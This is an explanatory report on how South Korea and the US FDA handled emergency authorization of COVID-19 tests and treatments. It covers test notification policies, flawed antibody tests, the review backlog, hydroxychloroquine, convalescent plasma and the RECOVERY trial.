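The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety also stopped taking applications on February 28, according to its *EUA(Emergency Use Authorization) Process for COVID-19 in Korea* (2020). It could do so because the five makers authorized by late March could together supply kits for 150,000 people a day, several times what the country was using. Closing applications kept the reviewers' workload manageable but shut out later and possibly better kits. Small and medium-sized hospitals complained that month that they could not use rapid antigen and antibody tests, according to *Why rapid diagnostic kit for COVID-19 is not used in korea* (2020).

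The ministry licensed tests much more freely for export than for domestic use. By May 20 it had licensed 73 products for sale abroad, 23 of them immune-based tests rather than genetic ones. Foreign buyers could not assume that a Korean kit had met the domestic standard. One Bioneer kit had no Korean emergency authorization but was on sale in Ecuador, Mexico and Colombia, and the evaluation *Poor sensitivity of "AccuPower SARS-CoV-2 real time RT-PCR kit"* found that it had poor sensitivity.

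South Korea ended its emergency authorizations for these tests on February 4, 2021, a year after granting the first one. Twelve fully approved kits replaced the seven emergency-authorized ones, with about four times the production capacity, according to Lee's *Emergency Use Authorization for COVID-19 Diagnostic Kits Ends*.

### Why South Korea was faster

Korean officials and scholars most often give legal preparation as the explanation. Kim argues that the American EUA, which Congress created after the 2001 anthrax attacks, suits the mass distribution of treatments, while the Korean one suits mass testing. This explains why Korean agencies were practised at authorizing tests, but not why American agencies failed. The American statute still allowed the FDA to authorize the CDC's kit in a day. The United States also restricted hospitals' own tests, but private laboratories in South Korea faced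 a restriction at least as strict. It did less harm there because the laboratories had a working kit to use instead.

The law probably helped most by giving officials a procedure they had already tried. Authorizing kits, recruiting private laboratories and starting testing took them about 60 days for Zika in 2016 and ten days for COVID-19 in 2020. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to reusing the Zika procedures for a test that worked on the same principle. Another 60-day effort starting on January 28, 2020 would have ended on March 28, a month after the Daegu outbreak peaked.

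Having several suppliers seems to matter at least as much. Only Kogene's kit worked at first, according to The Japan Times, so a government that had picked one company in January could easily have picked a wrong one. Suppose each company had a 10% chance of producing a good kit in the first week, which is close to the share of applicants that had won authorization by May. The chance that at least one of 20 companies succeeded would then be 88%. The real odds were somewhat worse, because the companies worked from the same published methods and could have shared a mistake. But if Kogene's kit had failed in the field as the CDC's did, Seegene's followed eight days later, and local government laboratories had the KCDC's own test in the meantime. American laboratories waited 25 days for a second authorized test.

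The effect of recent failure is harder to test separately, because that failure produced both the law and the working relationships. It may also have made officials quicker to act. Lee Sang-won, an infectious disease expert at the KCDC, told Reuters that the agency felt remorse over MERS and could not forget it. In the United States, however, the recent outbreaks of Ebola and Zika had made manufacturers more hesitant. Even with memories of MERS, success did not look certain to those involved in South Korea. Hong Ki-ho, who directed laboratory medicine at Seoul Medical Center, told the Los Angeles Times in *South Korea's rapid coronavirus testing, far ahead of the U.S* (2020) that "it feels like a miracle that it all came together like this".

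South Korea has about 51 million people, against 330 million in the United States, and half of South Koreans live in and around Seoul, which made some things easier. A courier company delivered the March quality-control samples to every laboratory, including those on the island of Jeju, within ten hours. A larger country also needs more kits, and therefore more suppliers and more reviews. The FDA would have had to authorize more than five tests. But size is a poor explanation for the shortage of American testing in February. The CDC had sent its first kits to 115 laboratories, about as many as were testing in all of South Korea in late March, and very few could use them. Decentralized supply does not explain the shortage either, since a single federal agency made the only authorized test.

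Luck also played a part, mostly in how much testing achieved. South Korea's 31st case, reported on February 18, led officials to a church in Daegu whose members they could list and trace. By March 10 they had tested nearly all of its roughly 10,000 local members, and about 40% were positive, which would be around half of the country's known cases at the time. By comparison, laboratories ran 192 tests for each case they found over the first half of 2020. Officials in Seattle had no such list for tracing early infections. South Korea was also lucky that the cluster came to light 11 days after private laboratories started testing. At the January capacity of 2,000 tests a day, testing the church's members would have used every available test for about five days. But the ministry had authorized two kits before anyone knew about the cluster, so luck cannot explain the speed of the approvals.

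### The limits of the preparation

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), who work for one of South Korea's largest independent commercial laboratories, report in *The experience and reflections of GC labs as an independent clinical laboratory* that such laboratories ran 85.6% of the country's coronavirus PCR tests through April 2022. National capacity grew from 20,000 tests a day to about 850,000 by February 2022, but the Omicron variant overwhelmed it. Daily cases rose from a little over 5,000 in late 2021 to as many as 600,000, and more than 95% of the infections that South Korea had recorded by the end of April 2022 came in the three months before that date.

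On February 3, 2022, officials reserved PCR tests for priority groups and sent everyone else to rapid antigen tests. From March 14, a positive rapid test given by a clinician counted as confirmation. Officials had not allowed rapid tests for diagnosis in 2020, when one missed case could start an outbreak like Daegu's. With about half of PCR tests coming back positive, a fast but less sensitive test was more useful than an accurate one with late results.

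The emergency law could not be used to authorize vaccines, and Kim counts the slow start of mass vaccination as a failure, in contrast to the success with tests. South Korea began vaccinating in February 2021, more than two months after the United States, starting with staff and residents under 65 in nursing homes and other high-risk facilities. Supply was part of the problem, because the government signed its contracts with Pfizer, Janssen and Moderna only in the last days of December 2020. The drug ministry could move quickly once it had applications to review, and it cut its vaccine reviews to within 40 days during 2021, according to *MFDS is speeding up the COVID-19 vaccine screening* (Lee, 2021).

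South Korea's success with testing may have contributed to its late vaccine purchases. The country had recorded just under 28,000 cases by November 12, 2020, so its officials had less reason than American or British ones to pay in advance for vaccines that might not work. The MERS outbreak had given them no practice at such decisions, because doctors and officials ended it by finding and isolating patients, without a vaccine.

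## Tests used before review, and the reviewers' backlog

On February 29, 2020, the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own coronavirus tests before it had reviewed them, and by early May it had issued four more policies of this kind. Under these notification policies, developers checked their own tests, told the FDA by email and could then start testing or selling. In most cases the FDA was meant to review the tests afterward, but its reviewers soon had far more applications than they could handle, so many tests went unreviewed for months and some for more than a year.

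### Five policies

The HHS Office of Inspector General counts five notification policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts four in *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022) because it treats the last as a revision.

| Date in 2020 | Who could start before review | Type of test | What had to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 29 | Laboratories certified for complex work | Diagnostic | An EUA application within 15 business days |
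| March 16 | Commercial manufacturers | Diagnostic | An EUA application within 15 business days |
| March 16 | All developers | Antibody | No application |
| March 16 (New York: March 12) | Laboratories certified for complex work, in states that chose to oversee them | Any | No application to the FDA |
| May 4 | Commercial manufacturers | Antibody | An EUA application within 10 business days |

None of the five covered tests that people could do at home.

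Developers had to validate their tests before notifying the FDA by measuring sensitivity, the share of infected people a test identifies, and specificity, the share of uninfected people it clears. For molecular tests run in laboratories, the FDA recommended at least 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, but it did not check a developer's figures before the test went into use. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel (2020), who ran the FDA's device centre and its diagnostics office, wrote in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* that they had put laboratories "on the honor system".

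Laboratories took up their policy quickly. Seven notified the FDA in the first week, 65 had done so by late March, and 245 by May 11. By comparison, the FDA had authorized 23 tests by the end of March. Laboratory and manufacturer associations told GAO that the policies were instrumental in expanding testing, though one association would have liked the FDA to loosen the rules for laboratories sooner.

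Eight states and Puerto Rico chose to oversee laboratories themselves. By April 2021, six of those states had drawn on the FDA's guidance to clear 91 laboratories to use 121 molecular tests. Gibbs and Javitt, lawyers who advised test makers during the pandemic, suggest in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System* (2021) that other states may have lacked the expertise or resources.

Most manufacturers of diagnostic tests waited for emergency use authorization (EUA) before selling, although policy allowed them to sell sooner. One that sold before authorization told the HHS Office of Inspector General that insurers would not pay for its test without an EUA, even though federal law required coverage of tests whose developers had applied for one or intended to. An EUA also gave manufacturers legal protection against claims for harm.

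### What reviewers found afterwards

Of the seven laboratories that gave notice in the first week, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had design or validation problems. Seven laboratories are too few to support a percentage, but a larger count gave a similar result. The FDA analysed 125 applications from laboratories, the first it received, according to GAO, and found design or validation problems in 82 of them (66%).

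Probably well under 82 of the tests were seriously inaccurate, although the FDA's published figures do not separate inaccurate tests from poorly documented ones. Gibbs and Javitt point out that a "problem" could be an incomplete document or an unclear sentence, and that reviewers often asked Gibbs and Javitt's clients for information that had little to do with accuracy. The two have an interest in saying so, but Shuren and Stenzel report that the FDA helped most of the laboratories correct their problems and let them go on testing. It refused authorization to several.

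For comparison with the 66% figure, one of the FDA's lead reviewers told the HHS Office of Inspector General that about 80% of all submissions needed revision, including those from companies that waited for a decision before selling. So the laboratories that started early may have prepared their applications no worse than anyone else, but their patients were already getting results before the flaws were found. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) treats the FDA's follow-up as critical for this reason, and argues that Congress should strengthen the agency's powers over all such tests.

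### The antibody tests

Most early antibody tests worked like a home pregnancy test. The user put a drop of blood on a cassette, and a line appeared within minutes if the blood contained antibodies to the virus. The body takes at least about five days after infection to make these antibodies, so antibody tests miss many people when they are most likely to need a diagnosis. The FDA saw the tests mainly as research tools and chose to spend its reviewers' time on diagnostic tests.

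On March 31, 113 members of Congress urged the health secretary to deploy antibody tests rapidly so that people could prove they were immune and go back to work, though nobody yet knew how much protection antibodies gave or how long it lasted. West, Kobokovich and colleagues counted 45 mentions of antibody testing in the White House's coronavirus briefings, some of them inaccurate (*Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, 2021).

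Within two weeks of the March 16 policy, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA they would sell antibody tests, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. By the end of April, 164 had, and more than 150 tests were on the market without authorization. Only 12 had passed a review for emergency use authorization (EUA) by May 4. Some sellers had previously marketed scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". One company, Bodysphere, falsely announced that it had an EUA, and news outlets reported its test as a breakthrough before the FDA denied the claim. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they could diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised 97% specificity, but the real figure was close to 20%, so about four in five uninfected people would have tested positive.

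The FDA's written policy described the tests as suitable for use "at the point of care", which manufacturers took to include doctors' offices and drive-through sites. In April the agency explained in an online Q&A that only laboratories certified for complex work could run them. Gibbs and Javitt say that some companies missed this notice and kept selling to other sites. For several weeks, some companies did not know about this limit, which was one of the FDA's main safeguards against misuse.

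In April the FDA warned doctors not to diagnose patients with antibody tests, and it arranged for laboratories at the federal National Cancer Institute (NCI) to check the tests. An FDA official told the HHS Office of Inspector General that, as far as the agency knew, the government had never before based regulatory decisions on its own formal testing of diagnostic products. On May 4 the FDA told manufacturers to apply for an EUA within 10 business days or stop selling their tests.

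It also required manufacturers to test at least 30 samples with antibodies and 75 without, and to show at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. With 75 antibody-free samples, that allowed at most three false positives. A test that wrongly flagged 10% of uninfected people would have had about a 5% chance of passing, so requiring even this small trial in March could have kept out the worst products.

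By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for antibody tests evaluated at the NCI lacked adequate performance data. The tests were not a random sample, because the FDA sent some for evaluation specifically to fill gaps in their data. *Real-world utilization of SARS-CoV-2 serological testing in RNA positive patients* notes that the evaluations were also small. Still, in June 2020 the FDA revoked the authorization of a Chembio test that had passed review, after the NCI's results showed that it performed poorly.

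By November 2020 the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of those that manufacturers could sell without an EUA, and by July 2021 it had removed a total of 268. It removed some because their makers had not fixed performance problems in time and others because their makers had never applied for an EUA, so the count includes tests that nobody had shown to perform badly. Removal did not bring back kits that customers had already bought.

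Shuren and Stenzel wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March policy was "flawed". Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests* quotes them as conceding that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". MedTech Dive reported that they also blamed government officials who promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

Bad antibody tests also appeared outside the United States. Spain bought hundreds of thousands of faulty tests, sent the first batch back and received a second faulty batch. Britain bought millions that Oxford University scientists found unusable. According to *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays*, most regulators allowed emergency use on limited evidence, and more than 700 coronavirus tests of all kinds were on sale within six months. Bad tests would probably have appeared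 in the United States even under a stricter policy, but the FDA would have had grounds to stop them before sale.

On March 16, the FDA issued two policies for test manufacturers. Few manufacturers used the policy for diagnostic tests, which required an application within weeks, while 164 used the policy for antibody tests, which did not. The prospect of a review may have deterred makers of weak tests. But the FDA took only three days on average to decide on applications that month, so the maker of a good diagnostic test gained little by starting before a decision. Demand for antibody tests also came partly from people who had been unable to get a diagnostic test when they were ill. The comparison suggests that the requirement to apply mattered, but doesn't show how much.

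### How many people were harmed?

Nobody knows how many patients received a wrong result from an unreviewed test. An estimate would need the number of people who took each test, its error rates and what people did after seeing the result. The FDA did not track how many tests anyone sold or used, and it could not say whether companies had made all the tests on its lists. When GAO looked at the websites for 25 of the unauthorized commercial diagnostic tests in October 2021, at least five appeared to be on sale.

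Complaints are no better a guide. By the end of 2021, the FDA had received 18,432 reports of problems with coronavirus tests, including false results. As of September 30 that year, officials had identified only five about unauthorized tests. They thought this might be because few people were using those tests. But the FDA did not tell the developers of those tests that they had to report problems until November 2021, so the number may be low only because the developers did not know.

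The effect of wrong results also depends on how common infection is. Suppose 1,000 people take an antibody test that just meets the FDA's May 2020 standards, and 5% of them have had the virus. The test will correctly identify about 45 people and wrongly tell about 48 others that they have had it. A test with a specificity of only 80% would wrongly tell 190. Some of those people might then stop wearing masks or avoiding crowds.

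The benefits are just as hard to count, because nobody has published how many infections the laboratories found while they waited for review. There is evidence that the notification policies quickly increased the number of available tests and let through tests with faults that a review would have caught, but not enough to tell whether the policies saved more lives than were lost because of them. The case for them is strongest in early March, when the FDA had authorized few tests, and weaker with each test it authorized after that.

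### More than 100 applications a month

In a normal year, the FDA's microbiology reviewers handle about 100 applications for diagnostic tests. From March to May 2020, they received more than 100 EUA requests every month on top of their usual work, and they were still receiving more than 100 a month in January 2021. The FDA authorized 320 tests in the first 12 months of COVID-19, compared with 17 in 12 months during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

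At first the FDA reviewed every application. An FDA official told the HHS Office of Inspector General that this "all-comers approach" was necessary because there was no national testing strategy. Many applications lacked data or reported results below the FDA's standards, and reviewers emailed back and forth with each developer until they could decide. One reviewer had 28 applications at once, more than twice as many as ever before.

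The FDA raised the number of staff working on these applications from 60 in March 2020 to 180 a year later. The average review time still rose from three days in March 2020 to 65 days by December 2021, and to 101 days for antibody tests. In October 2021 the FDA was making about 100 decisions a month, but it received an average of about 150 applications a month from February 2020 through December 2021. Moving staff to COVID-19 work also slowed reviews of diagnostic devices for other patients. In March 2020 the FDA left only two people in its microbiology division to work on anything other than COVID-19.

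Developers with FDA experience were much more likely to get their tests authorized. The HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed the developers who had contacted the FDA by May 2020 and received 237 replies. Of the 22 that had previously dealt with the FDA on both an emergency use authorization and an ordinary approval, 20 (91%) had the first coronavirus test they submitted authorized, compared with 64 (40%) of the 159 that had no experience with the agency.

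Experience probably does not explain the whole gap, because companies that already sell approved devices also tend to have more money and staff. The survey also doesn't represent all applicants. By May 2021 the FDA had authorized about 30% of the tests that developers submitted in the first five months of 2020. Even the respondents with no experience had a higher authorization rate, so developers who had succeeded may have been more likely to answer.

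The FDA tried to help newcomers with templates that listed the experiments to run and the data to submit. An application for full approval is about 1,000 pages for a laboratory and 2,000 for a manufacturer. With a template, a laboratory could submit about 40 pages and a manufacturer 100 to 200. Most survey respondents who used the templates found them helpful.

The FDA revised one template six times by the end of May. It first recommended contrived samples, then asked for patient samples once those were easier to get. By the time a reviewer opened an application, the FDA might no longer accept data gathered under the earlier version, and the developer would have to repeat the experiments. Of the 237 respondents, 153 found the changing requirements at least somewhat challenging. Each change was reasonable in itself, since better samples gave better evidence, but the long queue made the changes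 a problem. If reviews had still taken three days, a template that changed every few weeks would have affected few applicants.

In May 2020 the FDA began to prioritise applications for tests that people could use at home, tests that could process thousands of samples a day, and tests already on the market without review. It announced this at an online meeting for developers, but 50 of the 237 survey respondents had never attended such a meeting. The FDA did not make the priorities final until October, by which time some developers had waited five months or more to learn that it would not review their tests. In November it began giving developers only 24 to 48 hours to answer a reviewer's comments. By September 2021 it had declined to review 558 applications.

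South Korea had avoided much of this work by closing applications after about a month. Shuren and Stenzel came to favour a similar approach for future outbreaks, in which the government would pick a few well-designed tests early and have several manufacturers produce them in bulk. They argue that authorizing scores of different tests wastes effort. Given the failure of the CDC's kit, even a short list would need several independent designs.

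The backlog also prolonged the notification policies. By September 30, 2021, the FDA had authorized 412 tests, and its lists included another 370 whose applications were still unreviewed. FDA officials told GAO that by the autumn of 2020 they thought the risks of these tests had begun to outweigh the benefits, but the agency kept adding tests to the lists until November 15, 2021. By then, 65% of the commercial diagnostic tests listed had been there for at least a year. One antibody test stayed for 359 days before the FDA declined to authorize it.

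The FDA had never said what would end the policies, and GAO recommended that it decide this before the next emergency. In 2024 the FDA published a draft policy on the subject, which lists what the agency would weigh, including the need for faster access, the risks of the tests and whether authorized alternatives exist.

### Rapid tests at home

Most rapid home tests are antigen tests, which give a result within half an hour, whereas laboratory tests typically took one to three days or more in 2020. Home tests miss more infections, but a person who tests positive can stay at home the same day. The notification policies did not cover home tests, so they all had to wait for FDA review.

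The agency was also cautious about letting people collect their own samples. In May 2020 it halted the Seattle Coronavirus Assessment Network, a successor to the Seattle Flu Study that tested swabs people had taken at home. The programme had state health department approval and had applied for an EUA several weeks earlier. It had run about 8,500 tests and found dozens of undiagnosed cases. The FDA said that home collection carried risks and that the study could not continue without authorization.

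Until at least the summer of 2020, every coronavirus test the FDA authorized was available only on prescription. Shuren and Stenzel explain that a clinician could then interpret the result. To show why that matters, they give the example of five million people a day taking a test with 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity, when 1% of them are infected. The test would correctly identify 49,000 infections and miss 1,000, but it would also give 49,500 people a false positive, so slightly more than half of the positive results would be wrong.

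That is a serious objection to testing everyone once, but a weaker one to giving rapid tests to people with symptoms, who are much more likely to be infected. People without symptoms can also repeat a cheap test within a few days. If a test catches 60% of infections, two tests would catch 84% if their misses were independent. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because some people carry too little virus for either test to detect. Repeating the test also produces more false positives.

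The FDA published its first template for antigen tests on May 11, 2020. In November it authorized a prescription test for use entirely at home, and on December 15 it authorized the first such test without a prescription, more than ten months after it had authorized the CDC's test. In March 2021 it eased the rules so that a company whose test worked well in people with symptoms could sell it for repeated use by people without symptoms, in some cases without first running a separate trial in that group. By the end of 2021 Americans could choose from 16 non-prescription home tests.

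Reviewers were only partly responsible for the delay. Rinehart cites an estimate that home tests would have averted 117,000 deaths if they had been available from June 1, 2020. That was three weeks after the FDA published the template, and few companies could have run trials, won authorization and stocked stores in that time. Faster reviews could therefore have prevented only some of those deaths. An earlier template would have helped, as would government orders that made it worthwhile for companies to build factories. Rinehart also finds no single cause for the slow approvals in the winter of 2021–22.

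On October 25, 2021, HHS announced the Independent Test Assessment Program at the National Institutes of Health. Until then, manufacturers had generally had to arrange their own studies. The program's staff, working with the CDC, ran studies for them and gave the data to the FDA. The program gave priority to non-prescription tests that companies could make in very large numbers. By April 13, 2022, the FDA had authorized five tests that the program had studied.

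The programme addressed one of the main causes of the backlog. When the data for every product comes from the same government study, reviewers have fewer questions, and manufacturers with no FDA experience are less likely to run the wrong experiment. The FDA had seen similar advantages in the NCI's work on antibody tests 18 months earlier. The five authorizations in under six months do not prove that the programme was faster, because the FDA had also relaxed its rules and knew far more about home tests by then. But the HHS Office of Inspector General has since recommended that the FDA examine whether the government could run all such studies in an emergency.

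### The dispute over laboratories' own tests

In June 2020, the general counsel of HHS, Robert Charrow, wrote a legal memo to the FDA's commissioner saying that the agency had been regulating laboratory-developed tests without the public notice and comment that American law requires for new rules. The memo led to the August order in which HHS stopped the FDA from requiring review of these tests.

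FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* (2020) welcomed the freedom the order gave laboratories but noted that it could not undo the delays of early 2020. West and colleagues expected little benefit because the shortages were mostly in commercial tests, and they worried about small laboratories with less experience. No one has measured a large effect on supply in either direction, but the change created a practical problem because customers still wanted authorized tests.

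When the FDA stopped reviewing laboratories' applications on October 7, it also dropped those already waiting. For seven weeks after the August order, laboratories had kept preparing applications that the FDA would not review. In November the assistant health secretary, Brett Giroir, ordered the FDA to resume reviews and said he would ask the NCI to help if the agency could not keep up. Meanwhile, laboratories that already had an EUA did not know whether they could improve their tests without losing it. Gibbs and Javitt describe the same problem at companies whose authorized products depended on a partner laboratory's test.

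The Biden administration withdrew the order on November 15, 2021, the same day the FDA closed its notification lists. Laboratories using coronavirus tests without having applied for an EUA had 60 days to apply or stop using them.

Accounts of the FDA's earlier policy conflict. Gibbs and Javitt say the FDA let laboratories use their own tests without an EUA in the 2009 influenza pandemic, which helped testing expand quickly. FDA officials told GAO that they had expected such tests to have EUAs in six earlier emergencies, including the 2009 pandemic. Both accounts could be accurate if the FDA expected laboratories to apply but did little about those that did not.

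In May 2024 the FDA tried to settle the matter with a formal rule, which HHS had called for in 2020. Under the rule, a diagnostic test was a medical device even when a laboratory made it, and the FDA planned to phase out its general leniency towards such tests over four years. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal district court in Texas struck the rule down. Judge Sean Jordan held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, not a device, and that Congress had chosen to regulate laboratories under a separate law. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording of its regulations.

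The case was about ordinary regulation, but its reasoning seems to apply to emergencies too. The EUA statute covers drugs, devices and biological products. As Gibbs and Javitt report, the law professors Barbara Evans and Ellen Wright Clayton argued in 2020 that it therefore gave the FDA no new power over laboratory services. If courts agree, the FDA could not repeat its February 2020 decision to make hospital and university laboratories wait for an EUA. Those laboratories could start testing as soon as they had a test they trusted. The FDA also could not make them submit the test for review afterwards, and it was through such reviews that it found the problems in 82 of the 125 applications.

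## Hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma

In 2020 the FDA issued emergency use authorizations for two COVID-19 treatments on weak evidence while President Trump was publicly pressing for them. It authorized the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine on March 28 and revoked that authorization on June 15. On August 23 it authorized convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered, and over the next 16 months it narrowed that authorization twice. Meanwhile, a British trial called RECOVERY randomly assigned thousands of hospital patients to treatments. Its investigators found that neither hydroxychloroquine nor plasma reduced deaths among these patients, but a cheap steroid did.

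### The March authorization

Hydroxychloroquine already had FDA approval for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, so American doctors could legally prescribe it for COVID-19 without an EUA, and many did. On March 19 Trump said the drug could be a "game changer", and two days later he called for its immediate use. Prescriptions rose nearly 2,000% that month, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority that investigated the administration's pandemic response.

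The EUA was narrower. It let the government hand out drugs from the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medical supplies, only to hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kg and could not join a clinical trial. These drugs included chloroquine that the FDA had not approved for any use.

The request for emergency authorization came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of HHS that funds treatments and vaccines for emergencies, not from a drug company. The FDA addressed its letter to BARDA's director, Rick Bright, who objected that some imported doses came from plants in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA said it had sampled and tested the imported drugs. By June, Bright was seeking reinstatement after a transfer to another agency, according to Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs.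 coronavirus* (2020).

In its authorization letter, the FDA (2020) described the evidence as "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". The drugs had acted against the virus in cell cultures. A brief report on 100 Chinese patients described better recovery than in an unspecified comparison group. In a French study without random assignment, 20 patients on hydroxychloroquine, some of whom also took an antibiotic, had less virus after six days than untreated patients. The FDA reasoned that less virus would probably mean less illness. It also knew the drugs' side effects well from their approved uses.

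### Why the FDA revoked it

On April 13 Amy Abernethy, deputy to FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn, told him that a Brazilian study of chloroquine had stopped for safety reasons after patients on one of the doses tested died more often, according to Clyburn (2021), who chaired the House panel. On April 24 the FDA warned doctors against using chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 outside hospitals and trials because of the risk to heart rhythm, but it left the EUA in place for another seven weeks.

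The FDA (2020) revoked the authorization at BARDA's request and published a memo explaining why. One reason was that researchers had misread the laboratory studies. They had assumed that the drugs build up in the lungs to levels far above those that stop the virus in a dish. But much of the drug in lung tissue is inside cells, while the laboratory figures were for the drug in the fluid around them. FDA pharmacologists compared like with like in May and calculated that the authorized doses would leave far too little free drug in the lungs to work. A dose large enough to work would be toxic. The pharmacologists needed no new patients to find this, only publications the FDA had relied on in March, so a more thorough review might have caught the mistake before the EUA.

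The remaining reasons came from new evidence. In a randomized trial of 150 patients, those on hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no faster than the others. American treatment guidelines did not recommend the drugs outside trials. RECOVERY's investigators stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine on June 5 and then sent the FDA their preliminary results. Of the 1,542 patients on the drug, 25.7% had died, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 on usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results made a worthwhile benefit very unlikely.

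The FDA learned almost nothing from the patients treated under its own authorization. By late May the stockpile had sent state and local authorities about 2.4 million week-long courses of hydroxychloroquine. Hospitals were supposed to report each patient's outcome, but BARDA had received reports on only 1,763. Nearly a third of those patients had died, and without a comparison group nobody could tell whether more or fewer would have died without the drug. The FDA also found 109 reported cases of serious heart problems, 25 of them fatal. These were hard to interpret because it did not know how many people had taken the drugs, and 84% of the patients with heart problems were also taking another drug that can disturb heart rhythm.

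### Plasma and the 35% claim

Doctors have treated patients with blood products from survivors of the same infection for more than a century, hoping that the survivors' antibodies will help. Hahn told the House panel that the FDA had struggled to persuade academic researchers to run randomized trials of plasma for COVID-19. In April 2020 the agency instead joined with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, to start an expanded access programme, which gives seriously ill people an unapproved treatment outside a trial. The programme had enrolled more than 90,000 patients by August 13.

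The FDA planned to authorize plasma at about that time but held off when officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), including the director, Francis Collins, objected that the data were insufficient. Trump reportedly wanted the EUA by Friday, August 21, before the Republican National Convention opened on Monday. On Saturday he accused "deep state" officials at the FDA of stalling. Hahn called him that afternoon to say a decision was close or already made, and the FDA issued the EUA on Sunday.

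According to Clyburn, Hahn said at the White House that day that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 COVID-19 patients if the data held up. The figure came from FDA scientists' analysis of patients in the Mayo programme who were under 80, were not on ventilators and had received plasma within three days of diagnosis. Those whose plasma contained many antibodies were 35% less likely to die within a week than those whose plasma contained few.

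That is a relative difference, so the number of lives saved depends on how many patients would otherwise die. If 12 in every 100 patients die after receiving weak plasma, a 35% reduction leaves about eight deaths, so strong plasma saves about four people in 100. PolitiFact put the actual number saved at three to five in 100. Hahn also presented the 35% as the benefit of plasma over no plasma, although everyone in the comparison had received some.

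Trump and the health secretary, Alex Azar, made similar claims at the same event. Hahn's figure of 35 lives in 100 did not appear in the FDA's decision memo, BioPharma Dive reported, and the Mayo study did not support it. The next night Hahn tweeted that the criticism was "entirely justified" and that he should have described a relative reduction in risk, according to PBS NewsHour's *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus* (2020). He did not mention that every patient in the comparison had received plasma.

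The FDA's written review, *Clinical Memorandum* (2020), was more careful. It concluded that plasma "may be effective", which is the legal test, and that randomized trials were still necessary. Only two randomized trials had reported results, and both had stopped early. In the Dutch trial, 6 of 43 patients given plasma died, against 11 of 43 in the control group. That is a gap of about 12 percentage points, but in a trial this small, chance alone could produce a gap of about 17 points in either direction. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the benefit almost disappeared.

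By early 2021 several more trials had found no clear benefit in hospital patients, most of whom had been ill for about a week and were often making their own antibodies. Villa, in *Clinical Memorandum*, recommended that the FDA stop authorizing weak plasma and emphasize early treatment, and the agency narrowed the EUA in February. The memo also includes a broader version of the August comparison, covering more than 20,000 patients in the Mayo programme. Those who received strong plasma had a 7% lower risk of death than those who received weak plasma.

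In December 2021 the FDA restricted plasma to people with weakened immune systems. Three years later it licensed plasma for that group, and it then revoked the EUA as unnecessary (FDA, 2025). Plasma may also help others if they get it early. In a trial of 160 older people who had been ill for less than three days, 16% of those given plasma with high antibody levels developed severe respiratory disease, compared with 31% of those given a placebo. But most patients covered by the August 2020 authorization were already too ill to benefit in this way.

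### What 90,000 patients could not show

To know whether a treatment works, doctors need to know what would have happened to the same patients without it. The Mayo programme could not provide that information because it had no untreated group.

Researchers can compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, but the FDA's reviewer explained why this is unreliable. If two patients in the same hospital look alike on paper and only one received plasma, the doctor probably had a reason that isn't in the records. Death rates among COVID-19 patients also fell during 2020, for reasons that were unclear at the time. Suppose plasma does nothing, and 25% of hospital patients die in April but 18% die in July. Comparing July's plasma patients with April's untreated ones would suggest that plasma saves seven people in 100. Adding another 50,000 patients would make the estimate more precise but would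 not correct the error.

Comparing strong plasma with weak plasma avoids part of this problem, because doctors in the programme generally didn't know how many antibodies a unit contained. But the comparison can only show whether one dose is better than another. The same difference would appear if strong plasma did nothing and weak plasma did harm.

### The RECOVERY trial

The University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on March 19, 2020, the day Trump called hydroxychloroquine a potential game changer. Its investigators designed it so that staff on an overcrowded ward could take part. A doctor or nurse obtained the patient's consent and entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of the treatments on trial. Staff filled in one more online form when the patient went home or died, or after 28 days. The investigators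 took much of the remaining information from national health records. The trial included 176 National Health Service organizations, most of them ordinary hospitals.

The trial compared several treatments with one pool of usual-care patients, and the investigators could drop or add a treatment without setting up a new trial. Staff and patients knew which treatment each patient received, which can distort judgements about symptoms. That knowledge matters much less when the main outcome is death, as the FDA noted in its June memo. Britain's chief medical officers urged doctors to enrol patients in trials instead of giving them unproven drugs outside trials.

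The table gives the trial's final published results, which differ slightly from the preliminary figures the FDA received in June.

| Treatment | Patients given the treatment | Died within 28 days | Patients on usual care alone | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 27.0% | 3,155 | 25.0% |
| Convalescent plasma | 5,795 | 24% | 5,763 | 24% |
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 22.9% | 4,321 | 25.7% |

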